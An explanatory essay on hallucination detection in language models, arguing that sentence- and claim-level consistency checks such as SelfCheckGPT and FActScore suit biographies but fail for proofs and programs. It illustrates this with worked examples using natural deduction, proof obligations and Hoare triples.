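# Why sentence-level units of truth fail for mathematical reasoning and code, and how consistency checks must be adapted

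## How sentence-based checking works

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce fluent text that is sometimes false. Researchers call the false or unsupported parts hallucinations and have built many tools to find them automatically. Many of these tools split a text into sentences or shorter statements, score each one for truth, and then combine the scores. This works tolerably for biographies and other encyclopedic prose, but much less well for mathematical proofs and computer programs, where the correctness of one line depends heavily on other lines.

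*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard procedure in general form. A program splits the output into units, and a scorer gives each unit a number between 0 and 1. An aggregation rule, such as the mean or the minimum, combines these numbers into one score for the whole output. The check is sentence-level if the units are sentences.

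The scorer needs something to compare each unit with. If a trusted source exists, such as a Wikipedia article about the person, the scorer can test whether that source supports the sentence. Otherwise, the tool can use sampling consistency, which means sending the same prompt to the model several more times and treating agreement among the outputs as a sign of correctness. This takes extra computation but doesn't require a database or access to the model's internals.

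### SelfCheckGPT

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) introduced a form of sampling consistency that much later work builds on. They reasoned that if a model has learned the facts about a person, its outputs will contain roughly the same facts every time, while invented details will vary between outputs and often clash. They tested this on GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time. For each prompt, they generated one main passage with the randomness set to zero, then 20 more with it turned up.

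They tried five ways of comparing a sentence with the samples. The one that matters most here uses an entailment model, which reads two texts and labels the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Write $r_i$ for the $i$-th sentence of the main passage and $S^n$ for the $n$-th of $N$ samples. The entailment model reads the sample followed by the sentence and produces a raw score for each label; let $z_e$ be the raw score for entailment and $z_c$ the one for contradiction. Then

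$$P(\text{contradict}\mid r_i,S^n)=\frac{e^{z_c}}{e^{z_e}+e^{z_c}},\qquad \mathcal{S}_{\text{NLI}}(i)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}P(\text{contradict}\mid r_i,S^n).$$

A sentence score near 1 suggests a hallucination. The score for the passage is the plain average of its sentence scores.

Suppose a model writes three sentences about Marta Lindqvist, a fictional botanist, and the tool draws three samples instead of twenty. The scores below are also invented.

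| Sentence | Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Sample 3 | Sentence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindqvist was a Swedish botanist. | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| She was born in Uppsala in 1871. | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| She published a flora of Gotland in 1903. | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.40 |

All three samples describe her as a Swedish botanist, so the first sentence looks accurate. The second looks invented because each sample gives a different birthplace: Lund, Stockholm or Malmö. The passage's score is the average of its sentence scores, (0.02 + 0.90 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.44.

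In the third row, suppose sample 3 never mentions a book. The natural label is then neutral, but the formula leaves out the neutral score. If the raw scores are 5 for neutral, −1 for contradiction and −2 for entailment, the entailment model puts 99.7% of its probability on neutral, yet the formula still returns 0.73. A sample that doesn't address the sentence being checked can therefore score much like one that contradicts it.

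To test the method, Manakul and colleagues had people label 1,908 sentences from 238 GPT-3 passages, most of them about individuals. A sentence got 0 if it was accurate, 0.5 if part of it was wrong and 1 if it was entirely made up. Only 27% were accurate. The entailment variant's passage scores correlated with the human ones at 0.74, and a variant that asked a language model whether each sample supported the sentence reached 0.78. But the human score for a passage was the average of its sentence labels, so the experiment shows that the tool can track that average, not that an average is the right way to judge a text.

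### Natural language inference

The entailment model comes from earlier research on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text (the hypothesis) is true, false or undetermined given another (the premise). In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built the first very large dataset for this task, with about 570,000 pairs of English sentences. They showed online workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the scene (entailment), one that might be true (neutral), and one definitely false (contradiction). For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as the definitely true caption, puppies running to catch a stick as the possible one, and pets sitting on a couch as the false one.

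Workers were told to rely on the caption and their knowledge of the world. This standard is looser than logical consequence, which requires the conclusion to be true in every case where all the premises are true. It also leaves room for disagreement. When four more people labelled about 57,000 of the pairs, all five labels agreed for only 58% of them, though at least three agreed for 98%.

Contradiction is also hard to judge because it depends on whether two sentences are about the same thing. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both are about the same boat. Bowman and colleagues avoided this problem by tying both sentences to one photograph. SelfCheckGPT gets a similar benefit from biographies, since the passage and all the samples are about one named person, who has one birthplace.

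The entailment model in SelfCheckGPT was trained on a successor dataset, MNLI. According to *Lost in Inference* (2024), MNLI's creators used much the same method but drew the premises from nine sources of written and spoken American English. The method was not designed for proofs or programs.

### Semantic entropy

Entailment models are also used to decide when two answers mean the same thing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) uses them this way to measure a model's uncertainty about its answer. The usual measure is entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one output and high when it spreads the probability widely. Entropy is misleading when applied to strings of words, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as different outputs.

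Their remedy was to sample several answers and group them by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each entails the other when read together with the question. (Without the question, "Paris" is not even a statement.) If $c$ is a group and $x$ the prompt, the probability of the group is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it, and semantic entropy is the entropy over groups:

$$p(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}p(s\mid x),\qquad SE(x)=-\sum_{c}p(c\mid x)\log p(c\mid x).$$

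Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of France. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The three answers have different meanings, so ordinary entropy and semantic entropy are both 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", ordinary entropy is still 0.94, but semantic entropy falls to 0.33 because there are now only two meanings, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.

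Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a version for models that do not reveal probabilities, which uses the share of samples in each group instead. They also reported that the grouping can separate answers that agree but differ in detail. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the answers landed in separate groups and the method overestimated the model's uncertainty. A more basic limit of checking consistency across samples is that a model that has learned a mistake and repeats it every time gets a low entropy. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not help in that case.

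### From sentences to claims and spans

Sentences are an awkward unit of truth even for biographies. "She was born in Uppsala in 1871" could give the right place but the wrong year. Annotators labelled 631 of the 1,908 sentences in the SelfCheckGPT data as partly wrong, and Manakul and colleagues listed the problem among their limitations.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, measured how common it was. Sentences in ChatGPT's biographies held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. A label for partial support invites disagreement among annotators. Failing every sentence that contains an error gives the same zero to a small slip and to a complete fabrication. So they moved to what they called atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information. Others say atomic claims, which is the safer term,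 since the claims may be false. With $A_y$ for the list of claims in an output $y$ and $C$ for the source, the score is the fraction supported:

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{1}[a\text{ is supported by }C].$$

Against Wikipedia, ChatGPT's biographies of 2023 scored 58%.

Claim extraction is still a standard first step. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the usual argument for it, which is that correct material obscures an isolated error when a checker judges the whole response at once. The system in that paper extracts claims word for word, because a language model that paraphrases them may silently correct the mistake it was supposed to expose.

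Bouchard and colleagues ran many consistency scorers on biographies and on questions about science and geography, and their comparison shows a gain from smaller units. They report AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random correct unit above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing. Across ten pairings of a model with a dataset, the best claim-level scorer reached between 0.67 and 0.80, while no sentence-level scorer exceeded 0.72. However, these scores measure slightly different tasks. For one model's biographies, 72% of the claims were correct but only 46% of the sentences were. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a survey of hallucination benchmarks, warn against comparing such scores directly, because changing the unit changes what the detector has to predict.

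For long texts, Farquhar and colleagues turned each claim into a question and measured the semantic entropy of the model's answers. Bouchard and colleagues found that this method did poorly with very small claims. For example, the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor" becomes the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" She is also a comedian and a writer, so the model can give different answers without making a mistake.

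Some researchers checked spans instead of claims. A span is a stretch of the original text that may be as short as a name or a date. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* because extracting claims means waiting for complete sentences, and a single sentence can produce tens of claims that each need several searches. Rewriting the text as claims also loses the exact location of the error. Names, dates and citations have clear boundaries, so a small classifier can use the model's internal activity to flag errors in them as the model writes. Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025) still used sampling in *UZH at SemEval-2025 Task 3*. They matched each token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer with its closest counterpart in each alternative answer and scored the token by the median similarity.

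Spans are also difficult to use because people disagree about where an error begins and ends. Belikova and Rykov show that the same prediction can score from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the reference annotation marks characters, words, entities or sentences.

### Four assumptions

Whatever the size of the unit, the procedure makes sense only if each unit asserts something, a checker can judge it in isolation, and the units matter about equally. Tools that compare samples also require that a correct unit recur in recognizable form when the model answers the same prompt again.

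Biographies largely meet the first condition because they consist of specific statements that a reader can verify. Min and colleagues chose them for this reason and warned that the score does not suit nuanced or debatable material. The survey by Belikova and Rykov likewise covers only declarative content that can be true or false. Even so, when Min and colleagues reread 30 unsupported claims from the search-based chatbot PerplexityAI, five were matters of opinion, such as praise copied from a newspaper.

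Judging units alone is mostly safe as well. Lindqvist's birthplace does not depend on whether she wrote a flora. But even in this early work, some claims depended on others. Annotators for Min and colleagues marked 14% of the claims from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, as irrelevant, and most of these rested on an earlier claim that was unsupported. A related failure occurs when a paragraph combines two people who share a name, because each claim may be true of one of them even though the biography as a whole describes neither. The variant of FActScore in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) therefore sorts the claims by person before verifying them.

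FActScore explicitly assumes that all units count equally, and every plain average builds in the same assumption. This is defensible for a biography, where a wrong birth year does not make the stated profession wrong. Bouchard and colleagues found that replacing the mean with the minimum lowered the correlation with factuality by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. However, they also measured factuality as a mean over units, which favors the mean. They add that the minimum may still be preferable in high-risk uses, where any unsupported claim matters.

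Recurrence is the least reliable of the four, even in the kind of text these checks were designed for. Farquhar and colleagues noticed that a model rewriting the next sentence of a biography may describe the person's family one time and their career the next, without being uncertain about either, so they used questions instead. *DECK* (2026), which proposes scoring a claim by the share of samples that contain or entail it, still lists matching claims across reworded and reordered samples as an open problem. Biographies at least draw on a limited set of facts, such as dates, places, jobs and works, that can recur across samples.

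### Different units for different outputs

*FACTOOL* (Chern, Chern and colleagues, 2023) checks four kinds of output and defines the unit separately for each, instead of using the sentence for all of them.

| Output | Unit | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Factual answer | One fact, in at most 15 words | Web search results |
| Code | The whole snippet | Results of running it on test inputs |
| Solution to a math problem | One arithmetic operation with its result | The same calculation in Python |
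| Literature review | Title, year and authors of a cited paper | Google Scholar |

FacTool checks a code snippet as a whole instead of scoring each line. A language model writes three test inputs and three alternative solutions. FacTool runs the solutions on the inputs and takes the majority output for each input as the expected one. The snippet passes if its output matches on every input. This is still a consistency check, but it compares what the programs do rather than how they are written.

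The change was smaller for mathematics. FacTool dropped the average, so one false calculation fails the entire solution, but it still checks small pieces one at a time. Chern and colleagues describe an error it missed in a problem where a glass costs $5, every second glass costs only 60% of that, and a customer wants 5,364,765 glasses. ChatGPT multiplied 5,364,765 by 5, as if every glass were full price. FacTool missed this because it checks only whether a multiplication is correct, not whether it was the right one to do.

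## Why a proof is not a list of true sentences

Mistakes like the one FacTool missed are common in mathematics, where a bad proof can consist entirely of true sentences. Most sentences in a good proof can also be false, or have no truth value, when a checker reads them one at a time. The proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of two integers equals it, is short enough to show both problems.

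### The square root of 2, sentence by sentence

Here is one way to write the proof. The last column lists the assumptions in force at the end of each sentence. S is the supposition that √2 is rational, C is the choice of $a$ and $b$, and K is the choice of $k$.

| | Sentence | What it does | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppose that √2 is rational. | Supposes | S |
| 2 | Write √2 = a/b, where a and b are integers with no common factor greater than 1. | Defines a and b | S, C |
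| 3 | Squaring and clearing the fraction gives a² = 2b². | Derives | S, C |
| 4 | So a² is even, and therefore a is even. | Derives | S, C |
| 5 | Let k be the integer with a = 2k. | Defines k | S, C, K |
| 6 | Then 4k² = 2b², so b² = 2k². | Derives | S, C, K |
| 7 | So b² is even, and therefore b is even. | Derives | S, C, K |
| 8 | Now 2 divides both a and b, which is impossible. | Reaches a contradiction | S, C, K |
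| 9 | Therefore √2 is irrational. | Discharges the supposition | None |

A sentence-level check fails at sentence 1. A tool that extracts atomic claims and compares them with an encyclopedia would extract the statement that √2 is rational and rightly mark it as false. But the sentence is correct, because the writer isn't asserting the statement. "Suppose" adds it to the assumptions that later sentences may use, so that the writer can derive a contradiction from it.

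The next seven sentences aren't true when read alone either. For example, no integers fit the description in sentence 2, and "a is even" is neither true nor false until the reader knows what a is. Only sentence 9 is true on its own. If each sentence counted as one claim, FActScore, which measures the fraction of claims that the source supports, would give this correct proof a score of 1/9.

Sentence 9 has the opposite problem. It is true, and anyone can confirm it in an encyclopedia, but no earlier step in the proof may use it. Suppose a model writes the first two sentences and continues, "But √2 is irrational, so no such a and b exist." The new sentence is true, but the argument is worthless because it assumes the theorem it is meant to prove.

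### What can be right or wrong in a proof

In 1934, Gerhard Gentzen and Stanisław Jaśkowski independently described systems of logic built around temporary assumptions, now known as natural deduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* (2021) explains that Jaśkowski drew a box around each stretch of a proof that holds only under a supposition. Once a box is finished, a line outside it may rest on the box as a whole, but not on any single line inside. If supposing A led to B, the next line outside may be "if A, then B". If supposing A led to two contradictory lines, the next line may be "not A", which is how sentence 9 follows.

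Two years later, Gentzen published a version without boxes, in which every line lists its own assumptions. Such a line has the form $\Gamma\vdash\varphi$, where $\Gamma$ is a list of assumptions and $\varphi$ is a statement. It expresses the judgement that $\varphi$ follows from $\Gamma$. The second half of sentence 4, for example, becomes

$$a\text{ is an integer},\ a^2\text{ is even}\ \vdash\ a\text{ is even}.$$

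This judgement is correct whether or not √2 is rational. It is also the smallest part of the proof that can be right or wrong: without the assumptions, all that remains is "a is even", which is neither. Sentence 9 relies on the rule

$$\frac{\Gamma, A\vdash\bot}{\Gamma\vdash\neg A},$$

where $\bot$ stands for a contradiction and $\neg A$ for "not A". If the judgement above the line is correct, so is the one below it. The rule removes A from the list, so the final line depends on no supposition, only on ordinary arithmetic.

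A 1957 textbook by Patrick Suppes made the method practical by putting beside each line the numbers of the assumptions it depends on. The last column of the table above is a rougher version because it lists every assumption in force at that line.

The difference matters because logical consequence, taken strictly, is too weak a test. It rules out only cases where the premises are true and the conclusion is false. S is never true, so every statement follows from it, including "a is odd". Theorems are true in every case, so they follow from any premises, and a one-line "proof" that √2 is irrational would pass.

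A useful checker therefore has to ask which earlier statements a step relies on and whether those are enough. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, builds this into the definition of a valid step. A step with conclusion $\varphi$ is valid if

$$\Gamma,\Sigma,\mathcal{T}\vdash\varphi,$$

where $\Gamma$ now holds statements from the proof itself that are still in force, $\Sigma$ holds substantial results from outside, and $\mathcal{T}$ holds routine facts such as the rules of arithmetic. All of these statements must be sound, and the lists should contain only what the step needs.

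Sun splits the √2 proof into 15 steps and gives the lists for two of them. For "a is even", $\Gamma$ contains "a² is even" and "a is an integer", $\Sigma$ contains the fact that an integer with an even square is even, and $\mathcal{T}$ is empty. These premises don't contradict each other, so "a is odd" no longer follows. The text leaves "a is an integer" implicit at this point, so a checker can't compile the lists just by copying the previous sentence.

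This definition does not by itself exclude circular proofs, because the irrationality of √2 is also a sound outside result. A checker needs another rule barring the theorem being proved, and any result whose proof depends on it, from the list.

### Sentences that change the assumptions or the goal

In *Verifiable Auto-Formalization of Mathematics Using a Relaxed Natural Formal Language*, Hui, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe a proof as a series of moves on a proof state $\Gamma\vdash G$, where $\Gamma$ is the set of assumptions in force and $G$ is the goal still to be proved. Their system automatically translates informal mathematics into a language that a proof checker can read, a task called autoformalization, and it reduces every proof to four moves. A move is correct if its proof obligation, the exact statement in the third column below, holds.

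| Move | Typical wording | What must hold | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | "Therefore P" | $\Gamma\vdash P$ | $\Gamma,P\vdash G$ |
| Backward | "It suffices to show P" | $\Gamma,P\vdash G$ | $\Gamma\vdash P$ |
| Subgoal | "We first prove P" | Nothing yet | $\Gamma\vdash P$, then $\Gamma,P\vdash G$ |
| End | "This completes the proof" | $\Gamma\vdash G$ | Finished |

Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, keeps a similar record. *PROOFBRIDGE* (Jana, Kale et al., 2025) defines it as a list of open goals with their premises.

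"It suffices to show P" means that P implies the goal, which can be correct even when P is false. Suppose the goal is to show that n² + n is even for a given integer n. "It suffices to show that n is even" is a correct step, since n² + n is even whenever n is. But if n is 7, "n is even" is false, and the writer can't finish the proof this way. A step can also be wrong when every statement in it is true. To show that n is divisible by 8, it does not suffice to show that n is divisible by 2 and by 4, because 12 is divisible by both but not by 8. If n is 24, all three divisibility statements are true, so checking whether each is true would not catch the error.

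Lamport (2011), in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, found a hidden move of this kind in a four-sentence proof from Michael Spivak's textbook *Calculus*. The theorem is that a function f whose derivative is positive throughout an interval is increasing there. The proof begins by letting a and b be two points in the interval with a < b. This sentence is false for some intervals if it is read as a claim that such points exist, because Spivak's definition allows an interval with one point or none. Lamport rewrites it to say that it suffices to assume a and b are two such points and prove f(b) > f(a). The new sentence changes both parts of the proof state by adding a and b to the assumptions and replacing the goal "f is increasing" with f(b) > f(a).

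What a sentence does can also depend on its position in the proof. *Number Theory and Axiomatic Geometry in the Diproche System* (2020) describes a program for checking beginners' proofs that sorts sentences by function, such as assumptions, declarations and announcements of a goal. One of its examples is "Let k be a natural number such that n = 2k." After "Suppose that n is even", this sentence only names a number that must exist, but without that supposition it adds the assumption that n is even. Similarly, if sentence 5 of the √2 proof came before sentence 4, the writer would be assuming that a is even instead of using a result.

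Each case in a proof by cases adds a temporary assumption. To prove that x² ≥ 0 for every real number x, a writer might consider x ≥ 0 first and then x < 0. By writing "Suppose x < 0", the writer doesn't claim that x is negative, and whatever follows from the assumption holds only within that case. Lamport treats each case as a small proof with one extra assumption, and requires the final step to show that the cases cover every possibility. The proof is incomplete unless they do, but often no sentence in the text says so.

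The scope of a variable can decide whether a step in a proof is valid. Hui and colleagues discuss an olympiad problem about an unknown function f. One line of the solution gives the formula f(x) = (c + 1)/2 − x²/2, and the next concludes that f(x) = f(−x). If the formula holds for every x, the conclusion follows, because x and −x have the same square. If x is one fixed number, the conclusion does not follow, because the formula gives no information about f at −x. The wording is the same in both cases, so Hui and colleagues have a language model propose the scope of each variable. A program then checks that the proposal is well formed, but it cannot confirm that the model picked the reading the solution's author intended.

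Scholars disagree about how much of this language counts as assertion. Mohan Ganesalingam's book *The Language of Mathematics* (2013) treats rigorous mathematical text as pure assertion and sets the rest aside as commentary. Tanswell and Inglis, in *The Language of Proofs*, argue that proofs are more like recipes, which give the reader instructions. They searched for imperatives such as "let" and "suppose" in about five million words of proofs from preprints posted in early 2009. The thirteen verbs that mathematicians used most often as imperatives were significantly more common in proofs than in the surrounding text.

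The disagreement makes little difference to a checker, which must track the context on either view. Aberdein's review of Ganesalingam's book *The Language of Mathematics* (the two share a title) reports that the book lists the explicit introduction of assumptions and variables among the features that set mathematical text apart from ordinary language. The book also bases its account of meaning on discourse representation theory, in which each sentence updates a record of what the text has introduced so far.

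### Four ways for a proof to fail

A proof can fail in at least four ways, and a sentence-level check handles them very differently.

| Failure | Example | Likely result of a sentence-level check |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement | "If 4 divides n², then 4 divides n." | Flags it |
| A true statement that does not follow | "√2 is irrational and 8 is a multiple of 2, so √8 is irrational." | Passes it |
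| A valid step from a false premise | "If 4 divides n², then 4 divides n. Since 4 divides 6², it divides 6." | Flags the conclusion as well as the premise |
| A missing case | "If x > 0, then x² > 0. If x < 0, then x² > 0. So x² ≥ 0 for every real x." | Passes it |

The first statement is false because 4 divides 2² but not 2. In the √8 example, every statement is true, but the same reasoning would imply that √4 is irrational, since 4 is also a multiple of 2. In the last example, no sentence is false, but the case x = 0 is missing. The conclusion is still true, but the same two cases would "prove" just as well that x² > 0 for every real x, which is false.

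Errors are hard to count when valid steps follow from a false premise. If ten later steps depend on one false premise, a truth check could flag eleven errors while a validity check flags none, and the author can't tell from either result what to fix. Some researchers call the errors in the later steps accumulation errors. The remedy is to check the premise for truth and the later steps for validity, and to keep the two results separate.

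Sun describes a research-level proof by Aletheia, an AI system for mathematics. The proof relied on a general rule about covering spaces, a topic in topology, that is false as stated, although the step that applied the rule was sound. Three simpler checkers that Sun used for comparison repeatedly accepted the proof. Sun's own system rejected it because the system requires separate support for every outside result.

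### Adding up the steps

A biography with one wrong fact in ten is still 90% accurate, but an attempted proof with one invalid step in ten fails if its conclusion depends on that step, even though its mean score is also 0.9. Hui and colleagues therefore accept a proof only if every obligation passes, and Sun's system likewise requires every step to pass. For yes-or-no verdicts, this is the same as taking the minimum score.

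For probabilities, the minimum is too lenient. Suppose a proof has forty steps and each is right with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The mean and the minimum are both 0.98, but the probability that the whole proof is right is the product,

$$0.98^{40}\approx 0.45.$$

If each of a proof's 40 steps has a 0.98 probability of being correct, the probability that all of them are correct depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. If the errors always occur together, it is 0.98. If no two errors ever occur together, it is 1 − 40 × 0.02 = 0.20. So even exact probabilities for the individual steps don't determine the probability for the whole proof.

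Requiring every step to pass also means that a checker with a low false-alarm rate can reject many correct proofs. A checker that wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, again independently, will flag at least one step in 55% of correct forty-step proofs. The table gives the share of correct proofs that such a checker would reject.

| False alarms per step | 10 steps | 40 steps | 80 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
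| 2% | 18% | 55% | 80% |
| 1% | 10% | 33% | 55% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 8% |

Smaller steps make errors easier to detect and locate. But splitting every step in two doubles the number of chances for a false alarm. A checker with a false alarm rate of 2% per step on a forty-step proof needs a rate of about 1% on the eighty smaller steps to reject the same share of correct proofs. The rate may well fall that far, since smaller steps are easier to judge, but this isn't guaranteed.

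Sun's experiment gives some idea of how this works in practice, though it covers only 21 research-level proofs, 11 valid and 10 invalid. The system that checks steps against their premises rejected all ten invalid proofs and three valid ones. When the same model checked each proof as a whole, it rejected eight of the invalid proofs and, on average over three runs, 3.67 of the valid ones. Finer checking did not increase false alarms here. One likely reason is that the system re-examines every suspected flaw before rejecting a proof.

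The three false alarms were also systematic. The system gave the same verdicts in every run, and its errors involved conventions that specialists leave unstated. In one problem, for example, it flagged the possibility that a matrix had zeros on its diagonal. The stated definition allows this, but the experts assumed there were none. Rerunning the checker and taking a vote would not remove such errors.

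One comparison complicates the case against sentences. Sun also had the model check each proof one sentence at a time, without the lists of premises. This version rejected two valid proofs and accepted one invalid proof, so it judged 18 of the 21 correctly, the same total as the full system. It was probably closer to checking steps than to scoring isolated sentences, because the model read the sentences in order and was told to verify a proof. With so few proofs, a difference of one or two means little. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged all 21 correctly when told only to look for flaws and gaps, though Sun suspects that its training data included material about these problems.

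### Rewriting sentences so that they can stand alone

Defenders of atomic claims have a good reply to much of this. A tool that checks biographies can replace "she" with a name so that a claim makes sense by itself, and it could treat proofs the same way. Part of sentence 4 would become "If a is an integer and a² is even, then a is even." This is true, and a checker can judge it without context.

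The reply is correct, and natural deduction shows why. If B follows from $\Gamma$ together with A, then "if A, then B" follows from $\Gamma$ alone:

$$\frac{\Gamma,A\vdash B}{\Gamma\vdash A\rightarrow B}.$$

Repeating this moves every assumption into the statement. The result is the judgement $\Gamma\vdash\varphi$ written as a single conditional, so it is a proof obligation and no longer the sentence the author wrote.

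Producing it takes much of the work that splitting a text into sentences was supposed to avoid. The tool has to decide which premises the step uses, whether they are still in force, and how far each variable's scope extends. If it includes too many premises, the resulting statement can be vacuously true. For example, "If √2 = a/b for integers a and b, then a is odd" is true only because no integers meet the condition. If the tool adds a premise that the author never established, it repairs the proof instead of checking it. To prevent this, Sun's instructions forbid the model to verify a step by substituting a different argument.

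Sentences and obligations also don't match one to one. Sentence 1 produces no obligation, while sentence 4 produces two, one for a² and one for a. A case split produces an obligation to show that no case is missing, even if the author never states that obligation. To establish that a set of true conditionals is a proof, the checker must also confirm that every premise is either an assumption in force or already proved, and that the last conclusion is the theorem.

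Some evidence suggests that isolating inferences helps language models find errors. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) evaluated 24 models on tasks such as writing and checking proofs in simple formal notation. The models often made local errors in their own proofs that they could reject when shown the same inference in isolation. An isolated inference still includes its premises, so this supports checking one judgement at a time rather than one sentence at a time. The formal notation makes those premises easy to identify, whereas in ordinary mathematical prose a checker first has to work out what they are.

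## Why a program is not a list of true lines

Most sentences in a proof at least look like assertions, but most lines of a program don't assert anything. This Python function adds the integers from 1 to n:

```python
def sum_to(n):
    total = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        total = total + i
    return total
```

A Python range stops just before its second number, so for n = 5 the loop runs through 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the function returns 15.

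The line `total = total + i` has no truth value, because it is an instruction to add two numbers and store the result under the name "total". Treated as an equation, it would be false on every pass through the loop, because i is never 0. Whether the line is correct depends on what the function is supposed to do, so it would be right in a function that should add but wrong in one that should multiply.

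A program is correct or incorrect only relative to a specification, a statement of what the program must do and for which inputs. The five lines of the function above are correct if the specification requires the sum of the integers from 1 to n, but incorrect if it requires the sum of only the even ones.

### Hoare triples

Tony Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) introduced a notation for stating exactly what a piece of code achieves. Programmers now usually write it as {P} C {Q}, where C is the code, P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. It means that if P is true before C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards.

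Such a triple is true or false even though C is neither. If total is 6 and i is 4, running `total = total + i` makes total 10, so the triple with the postcondition "total = 10" is true and the one with "total = 15" is false. Like the judgement Γ ⊢ φ in proofs, the triple attaches the assumptions to the thing being judged.

Hoare's rule for assignments works backwards. For a condition Q to be true after `x = f`, Q with every x replaced by f must be true before it. For example, for total to be 10 after `total = total + i`, total + i must be 10 beforehand. Another rule joins two pieces of code if the postcondition of the first is the precondition of the second.

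Loops need an invariant, a statement that stays true however many times the loop runs. With I for the invariant, B for the loop's condition and S for its body, the rule is

$$\frac{\{I\wedge B\}\;S\;\{I\}}{\{I\}\;\text{while }B\text{ do }S\;\{I\wedge\neg B\}}.$$

Hoare's small language had only "while" loops, so the function body here uses an explicit counter. Lines starting with # are assertions for the reader, which the computer skips.

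```python
# {n >= 0}
total = 0
i = 1
# invariant: {total = (i - 1)*i/2 and i <= n + 1}
while i <= n:
    total = total + i
    i = i + 1
# {total = n*(n + 1)/2}
```

The invariant is true at the start because total is 0, i is 1, and n is at least 0. Each pass preserves it because adding i to (i − 1)i/2 gives i(i + 1)/2, which matches the invariant once i increases by 1. The loop ends when i is greater than n. The invariant limits i to at most n + 1, so i must then equal n + 1, and total is n(n + 1)/2.

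If the condition is changed to `i < n`, the loop stops one pass early. The invariant is still true at the start, and each pass preserves it. But for n = 5 the loop ends with i = 5 and total = 10, which satisfies the invariant but not the postcondition. The proof fails at the step from the end of the loop to the postcondition, and no line of code corresponds to that step. The missing case in the proof that x² ≥ 0 was hard to see for the same reason.

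Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. A twelve-line formal proof shows that when the program ends, the quotient q and remainder r satisfy x = r + yq, and r is less than y. The precondition is empty, so y may be 0, in which case the program subtracts 0 forever. The theorem is still true, because a Hoare triple only describes what happens if the program finishes. A program that never finishes satisfies every triple, much as every statement follows from contradictory premises. Hoare acknowledged that the rules gave no way to prove that a program stops.

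### When two programs are equivalent

The formula `n*(n + 1)//2` gives the same sum without a loop. The `//` operator divides and rounds down, but n(n + 1) is always even, so nothing gets rounded. The table compares the formula with the original loop and with a faulty one that runs over `range(1, n)`.

| n | Loop over range(1, n + 1) | Formula | Loop over range(1, n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 10 |
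| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Comparing the wording of these programs would be misleading. The correct loop and the formula look nothing alike but agree for every n from 0 up, while the two loops differ only by "+ 1" and disagree for every n from 1 up. This is why some consistency checks run sampled programs and group them by their outputs. Averaging scores over lines would also be misleading, because the faulty function shares four of its five lines with the correct one and could score 0.8 despite being wrong for every positive n.

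At n = −3 the loop returns 0, because Python treats such a range as empty, as Stanford's *Python range() Function* illustrates with `range(-42)`. The formula returns 3. We can't call either result wrong without a specification of whether n may be negative and, if so, what the answer should be. "The sum of the integers from 1 to n" doesn't specify either. One reader might find nothing to add and answer 0, while another might count down from 1 to −3 and get −5, which neither program returns.

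Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, build the permitted inputs into their definition of functional equivalence. If $I$ is the set of permitted inputs, programs $p$ and $q$ are equivalent on $I$ when

$$p(s)=q(s)\quad\text{for every }s\in I,$$

where running forever on the same input also counts as agreement. The loop and the formula are equivalent on the integers from 0 up, but not on all integers.

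The programming language matters too. Python integers have unlimited precision, but many languages use 32-bit integers, which have a maximum of 2,147,483,647 and wrap around to negative numbers beyond that. For n = 50,000, the sum is 1,250,025,000, which fits, so the loop gives the right answer. But the formula first computes 50,000 × 50,001 = 2,500,050,000, which doesn't fit, and ends up with −897,458,648.

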